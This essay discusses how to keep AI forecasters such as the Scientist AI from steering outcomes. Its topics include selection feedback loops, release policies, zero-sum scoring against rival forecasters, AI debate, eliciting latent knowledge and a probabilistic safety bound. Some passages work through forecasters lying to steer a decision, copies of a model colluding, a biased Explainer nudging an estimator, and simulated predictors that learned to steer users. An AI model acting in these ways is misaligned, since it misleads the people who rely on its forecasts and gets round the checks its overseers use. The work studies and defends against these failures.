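A frozen predictor gradually goes out of date, and freezing may not make it safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) leaves open when frozen AI systems are safe, since some researchers worry that such a system could still behave as if it were pursuing an objective.

Developers will therefore want to train a successor on newer data. Bengio and colleagues allow the next run's dataset to include the observed consequences of released answers, as ordinary records. In their introduction, however, they rule out any feedback loop in which the outcomes of release influence which future predictors are selected. Whether a lab can include these records without creating such a loop depends on how it uses them.

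Suppose a lab has two training recipes that do equally well on the fixed data but produce slightly different estimates of how depositors react. As a result, for banks like the one in the newspaper example, recipe A's predictor forecasts a 60% chance of a run and recipe B's forecasts 90%. Both figures are fixed points, so each becomes accurate once people have read it. The lab releases each predictor's forecasts for 100 banks.

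| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Announced chance of a run | 60% | 90% |
| Runs among 100 banks | 60 | 90 |
| Gap between forecast and real chance | 0 | 0 |
| Average Brier penalty | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Suppose the lab trains a second generation of the predictor and adds the 200 outcomes to the dataset, each with the forecast that preceded it. The new predictor can then learn two points on the curve of depositors' reactions to forecasts. This is useful, and nothing rewards the predictor for causing either result.

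If the records omit the forecasts, the new predictor learns only that 75% of these banks suffered runs. It might then announce 75%, which would make the real chance of a run about 77%, compared with 20% if no forecast were published. The new predictor would be treating the first one's influence as a fact about banks, even though nobody selected the new predictor for anything.

The lab might also use the outcomes to choose between the recipes. B's penalty is less than half of A's, so the lab drops A and uses B for all 200 banks the following year. That year 180 banks suffer runs, up from 150. Each training run followed the rules, but B scored better only because its forecasts made the outcome more certain. By choosing between recipes this way, the lab brings back the selection that the rules kept out of each training run, much as a journal can bias a literature by choosing which honest papers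 to publish.

The informal rule already covers the choice of checkpoint, and it should also cover the choice of recipe. Writing that choice down in advance would not be enough, because anyone could preregister the rule "keep the recipe with the best published record", which would pick B. Preregistration keeps drug trial researchers from choosing an outcome after seeing the results, but the problem for a predictor is letting the results of published forecasts influence the choice at all.

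The lab could compare the recipes in two better ways. One is to subtract the uncertainty of the outcome from the score, as Boeken and colleagues suggest. Both recipes would then get a penalty of zero, because 100 similar banks show the real chance of a run. The other is to ask both predictors what will happen if nobody reads their answers, and keep those answers sealed. That would test how well they understand banks, but not how well they predict readers' reactions. Neither method would stop customers from switching to the forecaster with the lower penalty.

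The strength of this selection depends on how many candidates the lab compares and how often it chooses between them. One choice between two recipes can favour a simple bias, such as announcing high figures, but is very unlikely to find a complicated scheme that requires many coordinated answers. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates can pass on about ten times as much information about what worked as one choice between two, and doing so every month would make the loop much more like ordinary training on consequences.

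### Choosing what to release

A release policy binds the scaffold and its operators but does not change the predictor. It matters most when a question has several fixed points. In the newspaper example, an operator could see that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if published. An operator who had bet against the bank's shares could choose 90%. The forecast would be accurate, so its track record would never reveal the motive. An auditor could detect the choice only by checking the published figure and a log of the rejected candidates against a rule written before anyone saw the candidates.

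Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for every such choice outside the predictor. Acceptable criteria include calibration on the fixed dataset, how closely a forecast satisfies the fixed-point equation, and a lower predicted probability of harm. The last would presumably select 10% for the bank. But it relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so someone could audit the rule thoroughly and still miss a bias in those estimates. Lu and Bengio therefore treat the Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification.

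Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a range set by a mathematical rule. In the simplest case, the calculation starts from the chance of a run if no forecast appears, which is 20% here. Publishing 20% would lower the chance to 15.8%, publishing 15.8% would lower it further, and repeating this leads to 10%. The system therefore reports "10% to 20%". The real chance stays in that range whichever part of it readers adopt, provided they don't react more strongly to a range than to the figures within it. With a starting chance of 65%, the same rule would give 65% to 90%.

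This leaves much less room for a hidden preference, but somebody still has to choose the rule. Heitzig also describes a version that reports a range covering every fixed point. For the bank, the range would be 10% to 90%, which treats all three fixed points evenly but gives depositors almost no information. A range does not fit directly into the Scientist AI, whose scaffold releases a single figure. It could be more useful in the guardrail, which could block an answer whenever the upper end of the estimated risk was too high.

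### When AI systems run the experiments

AI agents may run many of the experiments that determine a predictor's objective and checkpoint rule, and they can try far more versions of an analysis than a person can. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment that tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model, the instructions, the question and the treatment of extreme answers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse, so a researcher could choose which result to report. For example, they could select three models that all showed anchoring and present the agreement as a sign of robustness.

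Vaccaro proposes a form on which researchers register the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings and the rules for discarding answers. They also state how many prompts and models they have already tried. This disclosure is hard to enforce, because the date on a plan does not prove that nobody had run the experiment before. Secretly running an experiment first takes months and money with human volunteers, but may take only an afternoon with a language model. Full-scale training runs are closer to human studies because they cost too much to rehearse many times, so registering one in advance is better evidence that the plan came before the results.

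Software can also enforce a commitment. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared two versions of a system in which AI agents do social science, both using the same language model. In the restricted version, prewritten code prepared the data and calculated the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, then the causal argument, and finally publication. In the unrestricted version, the AI wrote its own analysis code and moved from stage to stage without approval.

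Expert reviewers found critical failures in 72 of 100 unrestricted runs and 16 of 100 restricted ones. The difference was largest for a population register from Qing-dynasty China, a type of data that was probably rare in the model's training. In a further 80 runs, the prewritten code and the human approvals each appeared to help.

The failures included invented references and code that did not run, so the experiment measures much more than selective analysis. People could also withhold approval from defective studies, which may account for some of the improvement. And 35% of the restricted runs still lacked a credible argument for cause and effect. Even so, a plan that the software enforces seems more reliable than one that authors can quietly abandon.

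A good plan does not guarantee an honest write-up. An AI agent could test a new training objective exactly as planned, without searching for a flattering analysis, and still describe a small gain as a large one. This would mislead a developer who relied on the write-up to choose an objective, so the commitment should include a complete log of the experiments.

### What developers could commit to now

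Developers could make most of these commitments today with little effort. Before a run, a lab can publish hashes of the dataset, the training code and the checkpoint rule without revealing them. An inspector with access can later confirm that the lab used those files. Large training runs can seldom be reproduced exactly, so the inspector would have to rely on logs and saved checkpoints rather than rerun the training. The lab could also publish hashes of its release rules, which are ordinary code. It will sometimes need to change those rules in an emergency, and it should publish each change with a date and a reason.

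The choice between generations is much harder to settle in advance. Even a lab that refuses to rank its recipes by their published results can hardly keep using a predictor whose forecasts appear to be causing bank runs. Withdrawing it would also be selection by consequences, and repeated withdrawals could favour predictors that give false reassurance. The lab can limit this effect by making such withdrawals rare, recording the reason for each, and choosing the replacement only by its performance on fixed data and sealed forecasts.

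## Setting interested parties to check each other

Divestment, blinding and preregistration try to keep people's interests from affecting what they report. A fourth approach leaves those interests in place and gives each person something to gain by exposing the others' errors.

### How much outside checks find

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 psychology studies from three leading journals. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The teams used the original materials where they could get them and asked the original authors to review their plans, so careless copying probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

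*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a larger project, tested 274 claims from 164 papers in economics, education, psychology and other fields. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The replications typically had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Some decline was to be expected, because the project tested only positive results and a few of those must have been lucky.

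People also disagree about what counts as a successful replication. Thirteen ways of measuring it gave success rates from 29% to 75% in the same project. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found in simulations that none of these methods is reliable at typical sample sizes, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information. Many failed replications are therefore strong evidence about a field, but a single failure is much weaker evidence about a single paper.

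Checking the original data takes fewer resources than collecting new data, but the result depends on where the checker starts. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes outside teams' attempts to reproduce 64 recent articles. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data. The result also depends on the checker's judgement. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data from 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of their estimates were close to the original figure.

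Few of these checkers were rivals of the people they checked, so the figures show what outsiders can find, but not how much more a rival would find. The figures also come from specially organised projects. The Open Science Collaboration points out that scientists' incentives favour novelty over replication, and that journals may dismiss a repeat test as unoriginal. Scientists seldom have as much at stake in testing someone else's findings as they do in their own.

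### A test designed by rivals

In an *adversarial collaboration*, rivals agree in advance on a test that could count against either of them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed this method. The Cogitate project used it to test two theories of consciousness and published the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

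Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene advocates, holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and locates it mainly towards the back of the cortex. Proponents of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed on three predictions, what would count as passing or failing, and how they would interpret each result, and registered all this beforehand. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data without the theorists.

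The teams recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as the picture did. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex, 25 tracked the picture's duration, which was enough for integrated information theory to pass. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the two bursts.

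Integrated information theory also predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised throughout the experience, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. Workspace theory had another problem: prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects, but showed no sign of which face or object the person was seeing. A second measure of connections between brain areas did fit workspace theory, but the rivals had not agreed on that measure beforehand.

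Neither side seems to have changed its mind. According to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, Kahneman had warned the team not to expect anyone to do so, however clear the results were. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and left room for each camp's own interpretation. Workspace theorists have since published their reading of the data, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes. Both camps can also revise their claims about where consciousness happens in the brain while keeping the mathematical or computational core of their theory.

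The project did get testable predictions out of two abstract theories, and it gave everyone else better evidence. But it took seven years, according to the Cogitate Consortium's page on the study. A predictor in training would not have to concede anything, because training adjusts it according to its score. Developers need to find a scoring rule that rewards a predictor more for exposing a rival's error than for steering the outcome.

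### Scoring forecasters against each other

A forecaster can profit by lying about the better of two plans, as in the example that Boeken and colleagues adapted from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In the 2010 original, the decision-maker wants a project to succeed and picks whichever plan has the higher forecast. The first plan has a 50% chance of success and the second 25%, and a logarithmic rule scores the forecast for the chosen plan. An honest forecaster gets the first plan chosen and expects

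0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693

If the forecaster reports 20% for the first plan and tells the truth about the second, the decision-maker picks the second, and the expected score rises to

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.562

The lie about the first plan is never scored, because nobody tries that plan. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always picks the plan that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single forecaster.

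Hudson solves it by adding a second forecaster and paying each one only for being more accurate than the other. With n forecasters, forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − (1/(n − 1)) × (sum of s(pⱼ, q) over all the others)

Here s is an ordinary proper score, q is the true chance of success under the chosen plan, and pᵢ is forecaster i's figure for that plan. The payments always add up to zero. In Hudson's simplest version, an optimistic decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each plan. The table shows what two forecasters, A and B, can expect if both tell the truth about the second plan.

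| A's forecast for the first plan | B's forecast for the first plan | Plan chosen | A's ordinary score | B's ordinary score | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | First | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | First | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| 20% | 20% | Second | −0.562 | −0.562 | 0 |

Under ordinary scoring, both forecasters score highest in the last row, where they lie together and the decision-maker gets the worse plan. Under Hudson's rule, both score zero in that row, because the rule subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's and a more predictable outcome raises both equally. Either forecaster could then score 0.223 by switching to the truth, so the joint lie is unstable.

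A doesn't benefit from overstating the worse plan either. If A reports 51% for the second plan, the optimistic decision-maker picks it, but A's forecast is less accurate than B's, so A loses about 0.141.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a set of reports where no forecaster gains by changing only their own) the decision-maker gets the plan they prefer, and every forecast for that plan is honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones guarantee this, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident. The incentive to forecast honestly is weaker for plans that nobody tries. The decision-maker can strengthen it by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable plans, without risking a terrible one.

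Subtracting the rival's score also helps with the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, although Hudson's theorems are about choices between plans. Suppose training compares the newspaper's predictor with a frozen copy of itself, and both forecast 97.3%. A small change in the published forecast alters depositors' behaviour, but this affects both scores equally and cancels out. The gap between 97.3% and the real chance of 93.7% remains, so training lowers the forecast until it reaches 90%, but does not continue to 10%. Comparison with the rival removes the reward for exaggerating but does not prevent a self-fulfilling forecast of disaster.

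### Hudson's experiments and their main assumption

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in the small simulated environment where an ordinary predictor had learned to steer its user. One version scored the predictor against an identical frozen copy. Another used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two different forecasts from the same model. In both versions, accuracy improved for the chosen action and across all eight actions, without the drop that ordinary scoring had caused.

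A second experiment began with predictors that had already learned to steer. Training against an identical copy reduced the steering about as well as removing the training signal that ran through the user's choice. With the pair that had different forecasts, steering fell faster and further, and users got better results. Hudson suspects this was because the users tried a wider range of actions. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule or added more forecasters, but none of these experiments involved predictions about the real world.

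The theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true chances. Without this assumption, a well-informed forecaster may still gain by steering the decision. Suppose everyone knows that the first plan has a 50% chance of success, while the second has either 5% or 45%, and only A knows that it is 45%. B reports the average, 25%. If A is honest, the decision-maker picks the first plan and both forecasters score zero. If A instead reports 51% for the second plan, the decision-maker picks it, and A beats B by about 0.087 because 51% is closer to the truth than 25%. A smarter B might expect this and adjust, but the theorems no longer guarantee that A can't gain by steering.

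Hudson acknowledges the assumption and considers it less worrying when both forecasters are part of the same model, because they then have the same information. But forecasters with the same information are also likely to make the same mistakes.

### Audits as outside replication

A developer can also have an outsider do the checking. Chan models this as an audit, in which a forecaster risks a fine that grows the further the report is from the truth. The audit resembles a replication by a team that had no part in the original study.

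Consider again the event with a 70% chance, where publishing a forecast pulls the real chance a quarter of the way towards it. If a forecast pulls the chance a fraction α of the way, the report with the best expected Brier score is

p + α(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α)

where p is the true chance and k is the strength of the fine. Without a fine, this gives 80%. With k = 1 it gives 75%, and with k = 9 it gives 71%, but no finite fine brings it down to 70%. With Chan's flat fee, even a small fine makes 70% the best report.

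Penalizing a predictor during training seems fairly simple, since a developer can subtract from its score. But if the score is otherwise fixed, the predictor learns only from the audit. If the auditor's estimates are all five points too low, the predictor will score best by making the same mistake.

Good audits also need many comparable cases. An auditor who observes 100 similar banks can estimate a 20% chance of a run only to within about eight percentage points. For a single election or war, an auditor can compare the forecast with little besides another opinion. Audits are therefore more useful for catching large errors in frequent forecasts than for training a predictor to make rare forecasts.

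### An untrusted generator and a neutral estimator

The Scientist AI's designers divide the labour differently. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which judges how probable they are. The generator corresponds to the Explainer, and the estimator is the predictor. The designers accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally.

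The system can search freely for ideas without trusting the part that finds them. Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor that can either answer a question directly or first have the Explainer propose relevant statements, then estimate whether they are true. For example, the predictor might assign a mathematical conjecture an uncertain probability until the Explainer proposes a proof sketch. The predictor can then assess each step and raise the conjecture's probability if the steps look sound.

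An Explainer with a goal could still influence a forecast somewhat by choosing what to mention. Suppose the right forecast of a bank run is 25%. A predictor with perfectly consistent probabilities would reach 25% whichever statement the Explainer raised. A real one might reach 22% after considering the bank's reserves and 28% after considering its nervous depositors, so a biased Explainer could push the estimate up by repeatedly mentioning the depositors. A developer could counter this with a second Explainer that looks for statements that would move the estimate the other way.

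Fornasiere and colleagues compare their design to the long tradition in computer science of pairing a powerful but untrusted prover with a weaker but trustworthy verifier. They cite work on AI debate as an earlier use of this idea for safety. In the basic version, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system, the author, has written a program too long for a person to review. Another system, the critic, claims that one function returns a wrong value. The author traces the calculation, and the critic objects to the step where the program calls an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version behaves differently. The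 judge then has to check only the installed version, not the rest of the program.

Debate fails if a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to check. Both debaters may know that the argument contains an error, yet the honest one can't find it. This *obfuscated arguments problem* appeared in experiments without being planned.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by giving the debaters different jobs. A prover breaks the claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither side can find an error in the probabilities, the estimator wins. A prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw so well that even the prover cannot find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator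 can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation.

However, the protocol rejects some correct arguments. A prover with a true claim can rely on winning only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the conclusion. If an argument has 100 independent steps that must all hold, its conclusion is about 90% likely when each step is 99.9% likely, but only 37% likely when each step is 99% likely. Hardly anyone can judge a step that finely, so rejecting such arguments seems reasonable, though it would exclude many long chains of reasoning.

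The theorem's own history is a small example of outside checking. The first version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main proof wrong. Three researchers who had not worked on that version found the mistake, fixed it and became co-authors.

The estimator in such a debate wins whatever the prover loses, so it has a stake in the outcome. LawZero borrowed the structure of a debate for its Scientist AI but left out the rivalry, and its estimator is supposed to have no stake. The design's safety therefore depends on the estimator being neutral. If the predictor had a hidden preference, no opponent in the basic design would gain by exposing it.

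### Debate experiments and computer-checked proofs

The best-known debate experiments gave debaters a text that the judge could not read in full. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue for two answers to a question about a story. Model judges who read the debate chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without any help. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Optimising the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging for this approach because it means that the debaters' stake in winning helped to bring out the truth.

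Judges do better when an adviser faces an opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters and found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate again beat a single adviser, but it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The models were much weaker than today's, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern, which is that debate seems to help most when a debater can point to something the judge can verify, such as a quotation.

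Computer-checked proofs largely remove the need for a rival to check the work. Suppose a company's AI model proves a famous conjecture and writes the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program verify each step. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. Even a model strongly biased toward the conjecture could not get a false step past the checker. A rival might still be needed to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture.

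That exception matters more outside pure mathematics. Programmers can also write machine-checkable proofs that software is secure in some respect. Such a proof might rule out memory errors, but only if the program runs a single thread and its input stays below a set size. Somebody has to choose those conditions, and a person with a stake could choose convenient ones, much as a drug company can choose a convenient question for a trial. A forecast of a bank run can't be proved, so whoever checks it must rely on outcomes or judgement.

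### Shared errors, collusion and weak judges

A second checker helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two predictors misses 10% of the errors in a set of arguments. If their misses are independent, only 1% of the errors get past both. If a flaw in their common training data makes them share half of their misses, about 5% get past both. Copies of one model could share even more, and separately developed models may have learned from much of the same text.

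Hudson's training method is less vulnerable to this than debate. The method treats the rival's forecast as fixed, so training still corrects a predictor whenever the outcome shows it was wrong, even if the rival made the same mistake. In a debate, people may never learn the outcome, and neither debater will point out an error they share.

Collusion is a more serious problem for joint scoring. The rule removes the reward for lying together, but two forecasters who both want the second plan for some other reason can each report 20% for the first and lose nothing. Either could gain by reporting honestly instead, but two copies of one program given the same question will probably do the same thing. Even one forecaster acting alone, if it had a goal of its own, could get the worse plan chosen by accepting the loss of 0.141. Zero-sum scoring only ensures that the score itself gives forecasters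 no reason to steer the choice of plan.

Developers can make collusion harder by training the rivals on different data, keeping them from communicating, and including a simpler predictor that the developers understand better. An honest rival can defeat an understatement when the decision-maker is optimistic, but it cannot stop an overstatement. Averaging the forecasts limits how far a single liar can raise a forecast, but it also lets the liar lower other forecasts. Hudson proves that averaging works with two forecasters. With three or more, averaging works only under further conditions, because one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest.

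Many forecasts also cannot be used for training because their outcomes are never known or come too late. Nobody learns what an untried plan would have done, and a forecast about 2080 cannot be scored this decade. Supporters of debate can reply that a judge's decision provides a training signal without waiting for the outcome, though that signal is only as reliable as the judge.

Debate may not be reliable enough for open-ended questions. Suppose two debaters argue over which of two research proposals is better, and the judge picks the better one 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The debater defending the worse proposal then wins 40% of debates. Training on those decisions could teach debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses, including any preference for text in the judge's own style.

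A debate might help such a judge by drawing attention to the decisive flaw. This works if the judge can confirm the flaw by looking up a fact. But there may be no such fact to settle whether a research proposal is promising, or how depositors would react to a warning nobody has issued.

### Where rivalry is worth using

Joint scoring is workable now for frequent decisions with quick results, such as which route to recommend or how much stock to order. It needs little more than a second forecaster and a subtraction. But Bengio and colleagues' informal rule forbids training on what follows from released answers, and the training signal still comes from there after a rival's score is subtracted. Labs that follow the rule therefore can't use joint scoring to train on live forecasts, but it suits labs that already train on them and want to reduce the damage.

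The split between generator and estimator fits the Scientist AI better, and developers can build it with existing methods. It protects against bad arguments but depends on a neutral estimator, so developers still have to train one. Formal proof is the best option for questions we can state exactly, but few questions about human affairs are that precise.

For rare and important forecasts, developers can still use rival predictors to find disagreements, even if they can't yet use them to settle which answer is right. They could put each question to several predictors with different training data and designs, and have people investigate when the answers differ widely. Agreement should reassure developers only to the extent that the predictors would have made different mistakes.

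## Whether a predictor trained without a stake stays without one

Under consequence-invariant training, developers never reward a predictor for what its released answers cause. This rule is enough to keep the predictor disinterested unless it can acquire a stake in some other way, in which case developers also need blinding, advance commitments or rival predictors to limit the damage. Bengio and colleagues argue that such training is very unlikely to produce a predictor whose hidden goal causes serious harm. Critics suspect that a system can develop goals simply because they help it predict. The Scientist AI is still mostly a design, so both sides rely on theory and on experiments with other systems.

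### Why serious harm would take many errors

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose replies have to pass a guardrail run by the predictor. To severely harm 100 initially healthy users, the chatbot would probably have to influence each one gradually over a long period. The predictor might have to misjudge 100 harmful replies per user as safe, which makes 10,000 errors, all in the same direction.

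Suppose 1% of equally accurate predictors would make any particular one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be

0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

The 1% only illustrates the scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. A network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. If one network in a million has a single flaw that causes all 10,000 errors, such as a tendency to underrate harm that builds up slowly, the share is at least one in a million, which is still rare but not astronomically so.

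In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) makes a similar argument using the board game Go. If only 1 move in 100 is good enough, and a player has to find a good one about 100 times, random play wins with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet Go programs beat the best human players because their training rewards winning. So the rarity of an outcome protects against it only if training also provides no information about how to find it.

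### The bound and its two factors

The designers first name a harm and limit how much the predictor may raise the harm's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the harm's probability. With a limit of 0.1, for example, the probability could rise from 1% to about 1.1%. A predictor is *dangerous* if releasing its answers, even after its own guardrail has screened them, would raise the log-odds by more than this limit compared with releasing nothing.

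Bengio and colleagues then group predictors into narrow bands of similar training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the exact Bayesian posterior. They prove that at every step of training

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If untrained networks are drawn with random parameters and grouped into bands by loss, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band.

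The bands matter because training moves predictors from high loss to low loss. Nearly all random networks are useless, so even if few of them are dangerous, most of the rare good ones could be. A short proof shows that training can raise the dangerous share within each band to at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average across bands cannot exceed that either. The hard part is showing that this product is small, and the paper concedes that nobody can compute either factor directly.

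A made-up example shows how much depends on C_bad. Suppose that 1 in a million predictors in the worst band is dangerous, and that every dangerous one happens to have a feature that training favours for reasons unrelated to danger, perhaps because gradient descent reaches such predictors easily. Only 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones has the feature. If training ends only at predictors with this feature, about 1 in 1,000 of the predictors it produces will be dangerous.

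| Features that training happens to favour | Dangerous share after training | C_bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| One | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Two, independent of each other | About 1 in 2 | About 500,000 |

Two coincidences were enough to make the bound useless in this example, even though nobody rewarded danger. But if R_shell were really 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, even a hundred such coincidences would make no practical difference.

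Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal about which predictors would cause harm. Any concentration on the dangerous ones would have to come from accidental correlations like those in the table. An appendix makes this more precise by bounding the dangerous share within one band by

exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ)

Here K measures how much training's accidental biases can raise the share, and K_μ measures how lopsided the random starting networks are. N is the number of different error patterns that would allow the harm. The protection comes from the last term, where d is roughly the number of independent ways predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how unusual a dangerous pattern is.

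In the simplest case, a predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose predictors can differ in 10,000 independent directions (d = 10,000) and 100 of them matter for the harm, so those 100 contain 1% of the total squared error on average. If a predictor is dangerous only when they contain at least 10%, the formula in the appendix puts the share of dangerous predictors below 10⁻³¹³. With only 100 independent directions, one of which matters, the same percentages give an upper limit of about 1 in 1,400.

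The strength of the protection depends heavily on d, which the paper takes to be roughly the number of questions one could ask. That number is enormous, but the paper acknowledges that the protection could collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary a lot without changing their loss.

### What the bound does not cover

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything a randomly initialised network could not do without incredible luck. It does not rule out a single unintended error, such as a predictor might make if it lacked data about a new drug and wrongly called it safe. It also does not cover people who use an accurate predictor for harmful purposes.

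The theorem uses the exact posterior to determine whether a predictor is dangerous. If someone has engineered the prior or the dataset to steer the answers, the posterior is biased too, and a harmful predictor may count as safe. This may also happen when the data contain no evidence of the danger.

The theorem also covers only one predictor at a time. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether several safe predictors remain safe when they interact, and whether an agent built on one would be safe. Even for a single predictor, they must assume the exact posterior would be safe behind its own guardrail. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, but small risks can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01, and these increases added together, the chance of that harm would rise from 1% to more than 99%.

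Finally, the predictor has to start from random parameters, not from a pretrained language model. The paper requires this because its safety argument relies on a predictor that has learned from enough contextualized data to distinguish facts from claims. Starting from a language model would also undermine the bound more directly, because the argument that dangerous predictors are rare is about random networks, and a language model may already have learned human drives by imitation. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that retraining an existing model would lose the mathematical guarantee, though he thinks it would probably still work.

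### Knowledge that the predictor does not report

A predictor's answers might not reveal everything it has worked out. Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center described this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. If people ask whether the diamond is there, the AI might report what it has inferred or predict what someone watching the camera would say. The two answers agree whenever people can check, so training on those cases rewards both equally.

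The Scientist AI's designers try to solve this by separating facts from claims in the training data. People would put their questions in the form reserved for facts, so that the predictor estimates whether the diamond is there, not whether someone would say it is. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the data includes verified facts, such as proofs and program outputs, mainly to teach the predictor this form. The predictor then has to use the same form for subjects like psychology or politics, where people have verified very little. If that fails, he expects it to give probabilities far from 0% and 100%.

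A predictor could also fail in a worse way, by learning to report what a careful checker would accept instead of what is true, since a proved theorem fits both descriptions. Bengio accepts that a predictor may report only what people could have deduced. He argues that it would then answer "unknown" to everything else, so with enough data and computing power people could still trust its confident answers. That may be enough for a guardrail, which can block anything the predictor is unsure about.

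Future harm is rarely certain, but the data and the prior determine its posterior probability. The guardrail checks whether that probability lies in some range, such as 90% to 95%, so the check has a definite answer even though nobody yet knows whether the harm will happen.

When an audience member asked which part of the plan would be hardest, Bengio said the meaning of the predictor's internal statements might drift from what people mean by the same words. He has arguments against this but could not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements. These tests would catch drift that makes its answers inconsistent. But a predictor that consistently reported what a careful checker would believe, whether or not it was true, might pass most of them.

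The paper also responds that the bound does not require a full solution. A belief the predictor cannot put into words is dangerous only if it leads to many coordinated errors about harm, and the bound counts those errors whatever their cause.

### Goals that help with prediction

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post, argues that the model that best predicts a body of data is probably a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses actions by their results. The post's reason is that a system that searches for whatever works can handle new cases, while rules of thumb work only in familiar ones. Other critics add that forecasting people requires a predictor to learn how they scheme, and that it might then apply this knowledge to its own situation.

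A commenter on the post objected that this assumes an existing agent whose job is to make its forecasts match reality. Developers normally fit a model to past observations and then extrapolate. Bengio argued similarly on 80,000 Hours that an oracle rewarded for its future forecasts might lie now to get more computing power, but that a predictor trained to explain past data would gain nothing by lying.

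That answers a worry about what training rewards, but training can also produce things it does not reward. For example, a network may have to search for good moves to predict a chess champion's next move. The network would gain a stake if it also searched its own possible answers for the one with the best effects, but searching for chess moves does not give it one. Hudson noted that training on past data cannot rule out a search over answers.

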